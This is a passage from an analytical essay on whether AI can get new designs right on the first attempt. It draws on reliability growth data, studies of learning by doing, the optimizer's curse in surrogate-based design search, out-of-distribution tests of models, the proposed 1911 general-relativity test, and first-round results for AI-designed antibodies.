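AI might also lead people to attempt more ambitious designs. If AI halved the harm from each new process step but companies then used twice as many new steps, their plants would work no better than before. A low failure rate on conservative designs would not show that AI could achieve the same rate on radical ones.

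Some failures are not caused by the design. Suppose a tenth of first-flight rocket failures came from faulty manufacture or mistakes at the launch site. A perfect design would then cut the failure rate from 45% to 4.5%, still well above the 1% needed for 99% reliability. To reach 99% without better manufacturing, the design would have to tolerate most of those faults and mistakes.

If we knew only that AI had designed a rocket, the human record would be a sensible starting estimate of its chance of success, and results could then change that estimate fairly quickly. Suppose AI designed ten new rockets and all ten worked the first time. That would be strong evidence of an improvement, because at the human success rate of 55% it would happen only about once in 400 times. It would be much weaker evidence of 99% reliability, because a designer with a 74% success rate would also get ten in a row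 about one time in twenty.

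## How much can be learned only by building and operating

People learn from operating what they design. Rockets fail less often after their first few flights, and the chemical plants in the RAND study worked better when engineers could use measurements from earlier plants. If a better designer could have worked out those lessons beforehand, AI might be able to skip much of that experience. Otherwise, even an excellent designer would need some early failures.

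### What falling costs show

Economists usually measure the effect of experience by cost. In 1936, the engineer T. P. Wright described how the cost of each aeroplane fell as a factory made more. This pattern, now known as Wright's law, is written C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b), where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets how fast costs fall. Each time cumulative production doubles, cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b).

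A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640, the eighth $512 and the thousandth about $108. The first doubling takes one more unit, but going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes another thousand.

For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a learning rate of 20% and a fall in price from $106 per watt to $0.38. At that rate, such a large fall takes about 25 doublings. Most other energy technologies have improved more slowly. Toribio-Ramirez, van der Zwaan and colleagues (2025), in *A review of methods to analyze technological change in industry*, collected 519 published learning rates, including these:

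| Technology | Number of estimates | Average learning rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 153 | 21% | −5% to 73% |
| Energy storage | 24 | 15% | −1% to 30% |
| Wind power | 115 | 10% | −6% to 38% |
| Coal power | 18 | 10% | 0% to 30% |
| Hydropower | 9 | 7% | −1% to 24% |
| Nuclear power | 6 | −5% | −49% to 21% |

A negative rate means that costs rose as people built more. The nuclear average depends heavily on one estimate of −49%, and the other five average about +4%. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues mention several possible reasons for nuclear power's poor record, including stricter safety rules, more expensive labour and materials, and interruptions in construction that caused builders to lose skills.

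Learning rates also seem to be lower for larger products. They averaged 21% to 23% for the smallest products, such as diodes and solar modules, but only 8% for gigawatt-scale power plants, probably because small, modular products are easier to improve by repetition. Repetition therefore helps least with the large, expensive designs for which a failed first attempt costs the most.

But falling costs don't show that the early units were wrong. A solar panel that cost $106 per watt could work well. Costs also fall because factories grow, materials get cheaper and researchers elsewhere find better methods. Suppose university research cuts the cost of a product by 10.6% a year, while cumulative production happens to double every two years. The product would show a learning rate of 20% even if the manufacturer had learned nothing from making it. Lower costs can also cause higher production, since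 people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

Faults in early units can even raise costs. Toribio-Ramirez and colleagues describe a model of gasification plants that allows for higher costs over the first few doublings, because new plants may be unreliable or hard to build.

Chipmakers track the share of chips that work, which is closer to a measure of correctness. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes improvements in this share to deliberate work on the manufacturing process, rather than to production volume alone. Some of what a company learned applied only at the site where it had developed the process, so that knowledge was lost when the company moved the process elsewhere. If deliberate work matters more than volume, an AI that learned more from each faulty batch might need fewer faulty batches, just as Claude Opus 5.5 needed less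 computing time for experiments than human experts did.

### How failure rates fall

Reliability growth, the fall in failure rate as engineers find and correct faults, is better evidence of whether a design was right. In 1964, J. T. Duane plotted data from machines whose faults engineers were fixing during testing. At each failure, he divided the total running time by the number of failures so far. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results lay close to a straight line. Engineers have since seen the same pattern in many industries, according to *Duane plots*, part of a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute.

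In Duane's model, the expected number of failures by time t is M(t) = a × t^(1−β). If t is in hours, a is the expected number of failures in the first hour, so it reflects the quality of the initial design. The growth slope, β, measures how quickly the design improves. If β is zero, the machine keeps failing at the same rate. β is nearly always between 0.3, for a team that is inexperienced or doesn't understand many of the faults, and 0.6, which is close to the best anyone achieves. With slopes in that range, each doubling of test time raises the average time between failures by 23% to 52%.

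One of NIST's examples is a machine that failed eight times in 1,500 hours of testing. The first failure came after 33 hours and the second 43 hours later, but the last two were 287 hours apart. The reliability growth slope is 0.437, and by the end of the test the expected time between failures was about 333 hours.

That would give it a 74% chance of completing a 100-hour mission. To reach 99%, it would have to average nearly 10,000 hours between failures. If its engineers kept improving it at the same rate, this would take about 3.6 million hours of testing, or 400 years on one machine, and more than 600 failures. With a better initial design that failed half as often from the start, reaching 99% would take only about a fifth as long.

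These estimates are very uncertain when there are few failures. In another example, from NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a machine fails ten times in 1,500 hours. The best estimate of its time between failures at the end of that period is 310 hours, but the 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

The model may also overestimate how much long tests improve reliability. Jones (2022) points out in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* that reliability usually stops growing once the failure rate is low enough. The remaining failures come from faults that are rare or that engineers can't correct. If those faults caused one failure every 2,000 hours, more testing could never raise the chance of completing a 100-hour mission above about 95%.

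Rocket engineers count flights instead of hours. The Aerospace Corporation (2019), a non-profit that advises the US government on space, predicts the success of national-security launches from the results of more than 800 American and European launches. Its models predict a higher chance of success the more flights a rocket's family has made. It makes separate predictions for small, medium and heavy rockets because medium ones have been the most reliable. For small rockets, it had data on 11 first flights, of which seven succeeded, but only one family had flown more than 20 times, so its predictions for later flights of small rockets are less certain.

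A simple average over all flights would hide this improvement. *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging* examines Centaur, an American upper stage that has flown on several rockets. Its overall success rate understates the risk of its first launches almost tenfold and overstates the risk of its last ones more than threefold. However, several of its failures came from design changes, some made to fit it to new rockets, so experience with one version did not fully carry over to the next.

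### What the failures had in common

Engineers have often tried to predict a rocket's reliability before it flies by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, as in Lusser's law. Guarro (2018), in *Launch Vehicle Reliability and Risk Metrics*, compared such predictions with the results of 597 launches since 1981. Thirty-seven of the launches, or about one in 16, failed because of a component. The predicted rate of such failures had typically been between one in 2,000 and one in 200.

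The estimates were so far off because they covered only random failures, in which a part breaks even though it was designed, made and used correctly. Guarro found no evidence that any of the 37 failures was random. The great majority came from mistakes in design or production, such as misjudging how much vibration a part would have to withstand.

*Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding, 2019) reviewed more than 50 failures of rockets, spacecraft and other major systems and also found that most began with human error. In 1999, for example, someone preparing the software for a Titan IVB rocket entered an exponent as zero instead of one. The staff who checked the software did not understand it well enough to notice the error. The tests used default values instead of the flight values, and launch-site staff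 who noticed something odd did not follow it up properly. The upper stage tumbled and left a military satellite in a useless orbit.

Engineers could have found the wrong number before the Titan launched. But counts of human error don't show how many faults people could realistically have found beforehand, because those counts also include misjudgements about conditions nobody had measured.

### Twenty-two surprises in a computer factory

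In *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) traced what engineers would have needed to know to prevent each fault in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One inspected the dots of solder paste on circuit boards, and the other was a robot arm that placed components on the dots. The machines had been in use for 18 months and two years when the study began.

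Interviews revealed 27 problems that were serious enough to need repair and whose causes the company had since diagnosed. The users or developers knew about five of them before installation. The other 22 were surprises, and factory staff noticed each one first.

| What the designers were missing | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The significance of something they knew | 10 | Solder paste could push components sideways |
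| Something the factory knew but hadn't told them | 5 | Some circuit boards were yellow |
| Something the machine's users introduced later | 5 | Operators wanted a quicker way to adjust positions |
| Something other engineers introduced later | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards let laser light through |

The robot arm used a camera to find metal patterns on each board. The factory had sent the designers sample boards, which all happened to be green, and the camera worked well on them. In the factory, it sometimes failed because it couldn't pick out the metal on light yellow boards. Factory staff knew that the colour varied but didn't realise that the designers would care.

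The designers knew that the boards would have solder paste on them, but they used sticky tape in the laboratory because real solder would have meant complying with expensive rules on hazardous materials. In the factory, the mounds of paste turned out to be firm enough to push a component sideways if its legs landed on their slopes.

Von Hippel and Tyre call this kind of discovery *interference finding*. When people put a complicated machine into a complicated setting, any mismatch between the two produces an obvious symptom. Engineers can then work backwards from the symptom to the cause, even if they hadn't predicted the mismatch.

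Working forwards is harder because a circuit board has many properties, such as shape, weight, stiffness and chemical composition, and almost any of them might interfere with some part of the machine. Which properties matter also depends on the design. Nobody needed to ask about colour until the engineers chose to use a camera, and yellow mattered only because of the particular camera and lighting they chose.

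Fifteen of the 22 surprises, or 68%, therefore depended on information that already existed. Most of the fifteen came to light within a month of installation. The 68% is a rough upper limit on what the designers could have foreseen, because a cause looks much more obvious after someone has diagnosed it. Calling the solder problem "known" is also generous, since the designers knew about the paste but apparently not how it would behave under a component's legs.

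The study is small, and both machines came from one company. The company could repair them easily in its own factories, so it had little reason to spend heavily on finding every fault beforehand. Von Hippel and Tyre note that designers of nuclear plants put far more effort into anticipating failures. With more effort, these engineers might have anticipated some of the 22 surprises, so the count doesn't establish how much they could have learned only by operating the machines.

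Tyre and von Hippel (1997) add in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* that people find different clues to a machine's problems in different places, and different ideas and resources for solving them. A designer who sees only what people at the factory think to send may therefore miss the clue that matters, as happened with the green boards.

### When the laboratory is enough

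Neither machine needed new science. Designers may have to learn more from operation where scientists understand less. *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (Pisano, 1996) compared two kinds of drug manufacturing. Companies make traditional drugs by chemical reactions and many biotechnology drugs in living cells. Both require a process that works in a factory as well as in a laboratory.

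For chemical drugs, projects that emphasized laboratory experiments more finished developing the process sooner. Biotechnology projects didn't show the same benefit and relied much more on learning in the factory. Pisano's explanation is that chemists understand their reactions well enough to learn in the laboratory what they need for the factory. Living cells are more complex, and engineers had no comparable theory or routines for them.

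This comparison measures how quickly companies developed a process, not how many faults it had when they first used it. Companies also chose how much laboratory work to do, so other differences between projects could explain part of the result. But the comparison suggests that the amount people must learn from operation isn't fixed. If AI gave engineers a much better theory of how cells behave in large tanks, biotechnology might become more like chemistry.

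Good preparation can also leave less to learn later. Vidal and Schilling followed ten teams that repeatedly worked on complex problems in strategy. Teams that studied more beforehand performed better at the start but then improved more slowly, probably because they had already made the easiest improvements. So a low learning rate could mean that the first attempt left little to correct.

### Which faults a better designer could remove

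Better reasoning would most likely have helped with the ten surprises that involved facts the designers already knew. If a machine and its factory each have 200 relevant properties, there are 40,000 possible pairs to check. If two properties of the factory can combine to upset one part of the machine, that adds nearly four million more possibilities. Human engineers can't think carefully about each of these, but an AI might. It would still need to know how the properties in each pair interact, and the surest way to learn that for the solder paste was to press a component into it.

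Avoiding the five surprises that involved facts known only to the factory would have required better questions. An AI could ask factory staff about hundreds of properties that a busy engineer would skip. It could also ask for boards chosen at random. If one board in ten was yellow, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one yellow board.

The other seven came from changes that people made after installation. No designer could have looked these up, though a very good one might have guessed that operators would want an easier way to adjust positions. The thinner coating was harder to foresee, because the engineers who introduced it were solving an unrelated problem some months later. The inspection machine's designers could still have made the machine less sensitive to the coating's thickness, or warned other engineers about that sensitivity.

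However, a change made months later can't affect a machine's first use. Such problems matter most for a design that has to work for years with no chance of repair. Von Hippel and Tyre contrast them with building the first supersonic aircraft. Its engineers didn't know all the stresses it would face, but they knew that the laws of physics would stay the same while they worked. Users keep changing what they want from a machine, so its designers may never finish.

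Companies could test how much AI can foresee by having it predict problems before they install a new machine. One AI system could work only from the designers' files, another could also question factory staff, and a third could also request laboratory tests. Engineers would record every surprise in the factory and trace its cause, as von Hippel and Tyre did. If the first system predicted most of the surprises, better reasoning would have been enough. If only the second or third did, the designers would have needed more information. Surprises that all three missed, and that did not come from later changes, would be the best evidence that people had to operate the machine to learn about them.

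Failure records would provide a second check. A designer who foresaw more faults would produce machines that failed less often from the start, which would appear as a lower a in Duane's model. A higher β would show only that engineers were correcting faults faster once they appeared. Faster correction helps with most products but comes too late for a critical attempt.

The AI would also have to avoid raising too many false alarms. Suppose it listed 1,000 possible problems with a machine, including all eight that would occur. Engineers would have to investigate 125 possibilities for each real fault. For a robot arm in the company's own factory, switching the arm on and seeing what went wrong would probably be cheaper. For a space probe, investigating all 1,000 could easily be worthwhile.

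## Whether learned models can be trusted on designs unlike their data

Engineers learn about a machine by running it, but an AI that designs a new machine usually has to learn from records of older ones. Its chance of success on the first attempt therefore depends partly on how much the new design can differ from those machines before the AI's predictions go wrong.

To design an aircraft wing, engineers might collect the shapes and measured drag of a few hundred tested wings and use them to train a surrogate model, which predicts the drag of any new shape almost instantly. A search program then tries perhaps a million shapes on the surrogate, and the engineers build the one with the lowest predicted drag. Researchers call this *offline model-based optimisation*, "offline" because nobody takes new measurements during the search.

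*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) describes the two stages mathematically. An unknown function f gives the true quality of each design x. The first stage chooses a surrogate model h whose predictions fit the recorded measurements as closely as possible, usually with a penalty for complicated models. The second stage searches for the design with the highest h(x), although the engineers want the one with the highest f(x).

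The surrogate therefore has to be accurate about the best designs, but *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the records may cover those designs worst. If the records already contained many excellent wings, there would be little reason to search for a better one. The search also creates its own distribution shift, because the surrogate was trained on wings that people chose to build, while the search selects wings that the surrogate rates highly.

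### Why the search finds the model's mistakes

The design with the best prediction usually turns out worse than predicted, even if the predictions are right on average, because it usually ranks first partly on merit and partly because the model overestimates it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the disappointment can be large.

Their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

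The same thing happens when some designs really are better than others. Suppose 1,000 candidates have true qualities that average zero with a variance of 1, and a surrogate's errors are independent and also have a variance of 1. The predictions then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking candidate has a predicted quality of about 4.6. Error accounts for half of the variance in the predictions, so on average it also accounts for half of that 4.6, which leaves a true quality of about 2.3.

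The search is still useful, because a candidate picked at random would average zero. But if a design needed a quality of 3 to work, a candidate predicted to score 4.6 would look safe but have only about a one in six chance of working. Building the ten candidates with the highest predictions would give a nearly even chance that at least one worked. Surrogates are therefore much more useful to people who can make several attempts. The nearly even chance is itself optimistic, because real surrogates make similar errors about similar designs, so all ten candidates might share the same flaw.

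If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of e, the highest of 1,000 predictions is about 3.24 × √(s² + e²) above the mean. On average, the true quality of that design is only s²/(s² + e²) as far above the mean. The table holds s at 1.

| Typical error, e | Predicted quality of the best-looking design | Its true quality, on average |
|---|---|---|
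| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

As a model's errors grow, so does the predicted performance of the design it ranks highest. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, is weaker when the designs' true performance differs widely, because a clearly better design can still rank first despite large errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in some of their original simulations, but this pattern remained.

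The table assumes that errors are equally large for every design, but they usually grow as designs become less like the training data, which makes the problem much worse. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 candidates are familiar, with a typical error of 0.5, and the other 100 are unfamiliar, with a typical error of 3. The best-looking familiar design has a predicted quality of 3.6 and a true quality of 2.9. The best-looking unfamiliar design has a predicted quality of 7.9 and a true quality of 0.8. The search will almost always choose the unfamiliar one, so adding those 100 candidates makes the result much worse. Kim (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, calls this *objective hacking*, because the search exploits the model's errors where it had no training data.

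### Keeping the search near the data

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate towards what was likely before anyone made the prediction. When the errors are equally large, as in the first example of 1,000 candidates, this halves every prediction. The same design still wins, but its prediction is no longer inflated. When the errors differ, the adjustment can also change the winner. It multiplies the familiar design's 3.6 by 0.8 and the unfamiliar design's 7.9 by only 0.1, so the familiar design wins.

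To make this adjustment, engineers need to know how large the errors are for unfamiliar designs, the ones they have measured least. A common shortcut is to have the model estimate its own uncertainty and subtract some multiple of it from each prediction. If the model's estimates are correct, subtracting the uncertainty once gives the familiar design 3.1 and the unfamiliar one 4.9, so the search still picks the unfamiliar design, which is the wrong choice. Subtracting it twice gives 2.6 and 1.9, so the search correctly picks the familiar one. But if the model estimated its typical error on the unfamiliar design as 1 instead of 3, that design would score 5.9 even after subtracting twice, and would win again. Such overconfidence is a real danger because the uncertainty estimates of deep learning models tend to get worse under distribution shift.

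*Conservative objective models* change the surrogate instead. Engineers train an ordinary surrogate and run the search for a few steps to see which designs it moves towards. They then retrain the surrogate with a penalty for giving those designs high ratings. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) objects that the designs found this way depend on the particular surrogate or search. A different search might find other overrated designs that the retraining did not penalise.

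A simpler method is to forbid designs that are too unlike the training data. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each candidate wing is from its 20 nearest neighbours in that data and rules out any beyond a fixed limit. It then checks on a separate set of 60 runs whether this limit and the uncertainty estimates were cautious enough. This check is valuable because nobody can tell from the surrogate alone whether the limit is right.

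All these methods make it harder to find radically new designs. In the last example, avoiding unfamiliar designs was clearly right because they were no better than the familiar ones. But suppose the unfamiliar designs also varied three times as much in true quality. The best-looking one would then have a predicted quality of 10.6 and a true quality of 5.3 on average. A strict limit would leave the engineers with the familiar design, whose true quality averages 2.9, so they would lose nearly half of the possible gain.

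The unfamiliar design would have about a 1% chance of being worse than an average candidate, while the familiar one would have almost no chance of that. A company making toasters should probably accept the extra risk. But for a critical attempt that needs 99% reliability, that risk could use up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for manufacturing faults or operating mistakes.

*Diversity By Design* (2025) takes another approach, making variety one of the aims of the search. This reduces the chance that every design in a batch depends on the same mistake, but it only helps engineers who can build and test more than one design.

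### Tests on unfamiliar materials and molecules

Researchers can measure how much worse a model's predictions get on unfamiliar designs by withholding part of the data during training and then testing the model on it. The main difficulty is choosing data to withhold that really differ from the rest.

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on kinds of materials left out of their training data. Some tests left out every material containing a particular chemical element, or any element from a particular row or column of the periodic table. Others left out groups of materials with similar crystal structures. The models, including quite simple ones, did surprisingly well on many of these tests.

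The main reason was that most of the hidden materials were not very unusual. A model trained without cobalt has still been trained on similar compounds of iron and nickel, cobalt's neighbours in the periodic table, and can often estimate cobalt's behaviour from theirs. This is *interpolation*, filling in gaps between known cases, although researchers had called such tests out-of-distribution. When the hidden materials lay outside the region covered by the training data, the models did badly, and training on more data or for longer helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

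*BOOM* (Antoniuk and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 140 combinations of models and prediction tasks on molecules, keeping those with the most unusual values of the predicted property out of the training data. This is close to a designer's problem, because designers usually want a molecule that is better than the known ones. Even the best model's average error was about three times as large on the held-out molecules as on ordinary ones. Some models with suitable built-in assumptions did well on simple properties, but none did well on everything. In the example of 1,000 candidates, tripling the typical error from 1 to 3 would reduce the share of the winner's predicted quality that is real from a half to a tenth.

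Test cases that are newer than a model's training data aren't necessarily unlike that data either. Škrinjar and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested four leading models that predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, will fit into a protein. All 2,600 test cases became public after the models' training data ended, but many closely resembled older cases. The models were much less accurate on cases that differed from anything in the training data, and an average over all 2,600 would have hidden this.

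Early tests of language models' reasoning had the same weakness. In 2024, researchers wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school problems, to find out whether models had memorised the originals. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest showed little or no drop, which was good evidence that they had not simply memorised the answers. The test gave little evidence of how well models reason about unfamiliar problems, because the new problems were made as similar to the old ones as possible.

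More recent tests involve more than new examples of an old problem. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives AI agents observations from several sciences and lets them run long series of experiments to find a mechanism that explains the observations. In one task, they must find a law for how ice shelves flow. The agents' mechanisms predicted the results more accurately than those of human scientists but gave much less scientific insight. This lack of insight may not matter for a design that will be used under the tested conditions, but it matters more when conditions change, because a formula can fit every available measurement without describing what causes them.

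Tests of the complete design procedure can also be misleading when a learned model scores the designs. Design-Bench, an older collection of offline optimisation problems, includes the design of new superconductors. Building each one would be slow, so the benchmark uses a second learned model to score them. A design can then score well because both models overestimate how well it would work.

### Whether more knowledge makes new designs familiar

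How unfamiliar a design is to a model depends on what the model has already learned. Suppose two models predict how long a pendulum takes to swing back and forth, and both have data only for lengths between 0.1 and 1 metre. One draws a straight line through the two ends of its data and predicts about 14 seconds for a 9-metre pendulum. The other uses the rule that the time is proportional to the square root of the length, and correctly predicts about 6 seconds, even though the pendulum is just as far outside its data.

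The best argument for expecting larger and more general AI to do well on new designs is that it may have learned from a wider range of subjects. A surrogate model trained only on a few hundred wings has no other data to draw on. A general AI system may also have learned fluid dynamics, the history of aircraft accidents and how ships' propellers behave, so a strange new wing may be a fairly ordinary combination of things it has learned. It could also run a reliable physics simulation instead of relying on its own prediction. Engineers can build known laws into a learned model too, for example by forcing it to conserve energy.

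However, a model can predict well without learning the law it would need to predict cases unlike its data. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned to predict the planets' paths, but when the researchers tried to extract the law behind its predictions, they found a different wrong law for each planetary system. Testing the model only on more planets of the same kind would not have revealed this failure.

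*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI for physics has recently been moving away from explicit laws. Early programs searched for equations that fitted the data, whereas many of the best-known recent systems are neural networks that predict accurately without equations. The paper compares these systems to ancient astronomers, who could predict eclipses without knowing about gravity, though it admits that the comparison is rough and that there are many exceptions.

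Greater scale should therefore help when it gives a model the right law or facts about the new situation. More examples of familiar designs may not help at all, as Li and colleagues found with materials. This explains why the same kind of technology can look reliable in one test and unreliable in another.

### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test of whether AI can go beyond what it has learned. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (February 2026), he suggested training an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He considers this a test of AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, and said AI was still a few years from passing it. By October, he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind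 Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

Reports of the proposal differ. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) also gives the date as 1911 and calls the proposal the "Einstein Test". In 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), the AI knows only science published before 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

The 1911 version gives the AI a considerable head start. By then, Einstein had already published the idea that nobody in a small closed room could tell gravity from acceleration. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and mathematicians had worked out how to do calculus on curved spaces. The AI would still have to infer that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations.

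In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing new explanations (abduction), which he distinguishes from finding patterns in data (induction) and working out the consequences of assumptions (deduction). He accepts that a modern model could plausibly have done the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had very little data that pointed to those assumptions, so he could not have found them as a pattern, and he could not have deduced them because they were his starting point. Zahavy suggests giving AI a physically realistic model of the world so that it can run thought experiments.

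He explains well why general relativity is a harder test than predicting more planetary orbits, but he doesn't establish that language models could never pass it. A model with no mechanism designed for abduction might still be able to do it. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force, although he added that it had also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The result falls short of a new theory of gravity, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only deduce and only people can invent.

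### Attempts to build an AI from the past

Telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 isn't enough to run Hassabis's test. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question. Researchers have therefore started training new models entirely on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift and descriptions of observations that led to modern physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in separate packets, but it could not develop the idea. When it failed,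 it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. The model can't be used for the 1911 test because its training data includes general relativity, but that data should contain nothing about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed it and some related models a few short Python programs and asked them to write others.

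The models solved a few of the problems, but only with single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. The results improved slowly with model size. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and one correct answer counted as solving it. As with the office tasks described earlier, a model can score well on that measure and still be very unreliable on its first attempt.

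Information from after the cutoff also gets into the training data. When asked about 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some of his laws. Old documents can carry the wrong date, and modern editions can add new introductions or notes. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. Recalling events from after the cutoff shows that something has leaked, but a model could fail every question about later events and still have read one modern sentence about curved space.

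So far, the failures are weak evidence against AI in general. These models are much smaller than today's best and were trained on far less text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, though a cutoff of 1911 would leave less. Talkie's training data is also mostly in English. Einstein published his early papers in German, so a person who had read only English books might have failed for the same reason.

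Levine and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing talkie with a "modern twin", a model of the same design trained on web pages. Talkie does worse on standard tests, but about half of the difference disappears when they remove questions that nobody in 1930 could have understood. They suspect that errors in scanning old documents and the different mix of subjects explain some of the rest. Without the comparison, researchers could easily mistake the effects of bad scans for an inability to generalize beyond the training data.

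Other tests avoid the shortage of old text. Shalyt and colleagues discuss artificial worlds with hidden laws, which even the largest modern models could not have read about. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms, though a model might still recognise them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asks AI to propose research questions from astronomy papers published before a certain date, then compares those questions with what astronomers studied next. This method can control which papers the AI looks up, but the paper acknowledges that a modern model may already know what happened.

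Passing the 1911 test would not show that an AI gets things right the first time, though it would be a remarkable achievement. Einstein himself made an early mistake about the bending of starlight, and in 1913 he published a version of his theory with the wrong equations. He could correct these mistakes because a failed theory does no damage. An AI that produced general relativity once in a thousand attempts might pass the test, since physicists could check its answers against Mercury's orbit, and still be terrible at designing something that people could try only once.

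An AI that failed the test could still produce good designs, because most machines need no new laws of physics. Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and they cite examples of AI making the first two kinds but not the third. A new wing or medicine is a new solution, the kind of discovery AI has been most successful at.

### Evidence that would justify more trust

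*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats rediscovering a known result as weak evidence of creativity, because the answer may have been in the AI's training data. It rates tests with a training-data cutoff date as stronger evidence, and solving a problem that nobody has solved as the strongest. Researchers should record the question, the system and any human help beforehand, then check the result independently.

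The most useful test of a surrogate model would use the designs the AI selects. Researchers usually test surrogates on randomly chosen held-out cases, and a model can look accurate on these even if a search using it selects the few designs it gets badly wrong. Researchers should run many separate searches at different distances from the training data, record the predicted quality of each search's winner, and build every winner to check the predictions.

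In the example with 1,000 candidates, the winner fell short of its prediction by 2.3 on average. Results from 50 such searches would measure that shortfall to within about 0.2. If designs far from the data performed as well as the AI predicted, across several kinds of machine or molecule, there would be good reason to accept that unfamiliarity was no longer much of an obstacle for that AI. If the shortfall kept growing with distance from the data, even for systems with much more general knowledge, there would be little reason to expect scale alone to solve the problem. Fifty successes with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so an AI could pass this test and remain far from reliable enough for a critical attempt.

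## How designs made by AI have done at their first test

Companies have made and tested large numbers of AI-designed antibodies. An antibody is a protein that sticks to one particular target, such as part of a virus. The immune system makes antibodies naturally, and many medicines are antibodies that stick to a protein involved in a disease. Researchers usually find new ones by immunising animals or screening enormous collections of antibodies. An AI model instead starts from the target's shape and designs the loops at the antibody's tips, which do most of the sticking. A design counts as a hit if it sticks to its target in a laboratory test.

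### Antibodies that bind

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) describes a model, Chai-2, that designed up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, contained no antibody bound to any of these targets. In a single round of tests, 16% of the designs bound their targets, more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. At least one design worked for half of the targets, and the whole process took less than two weeks.

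These two figures are inconsistent with independent attempts. The formula for repeated attempts gives 20 independent designs with a 16% hit rate a 97% chance of including at least one hit, so about 50 of the 52 targets should have had one. Only 26 did, so the failures must cluster by target. The simplest explanation is that Chai-2 had a 32% hit rate on half of the targets and no chance on the rest. If so, making 200 designs for each target would have helped very little.

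Other developers have run similar tests. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) describes a model from Latent Labs, and *Origin-1* and Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* describe models of the same names.

| Model | Targets | Designs tested for each target | Targets with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-2 | 52 | up to 20 | 50% |
| Latent-X2 | 18 | 4 to 24 in each format | 50% |
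| Origin-1 | 10 | fewer than 100 | 40% |
| JAM-2 | 16 | 90 (45 in each of two formats) | 100% |

The developers reported all these results themselves, and their tasks differed. Origin-1's designs targeted sites where no one had a structure of any protein attached, so its 40% may be as impressive as the others' 50%.

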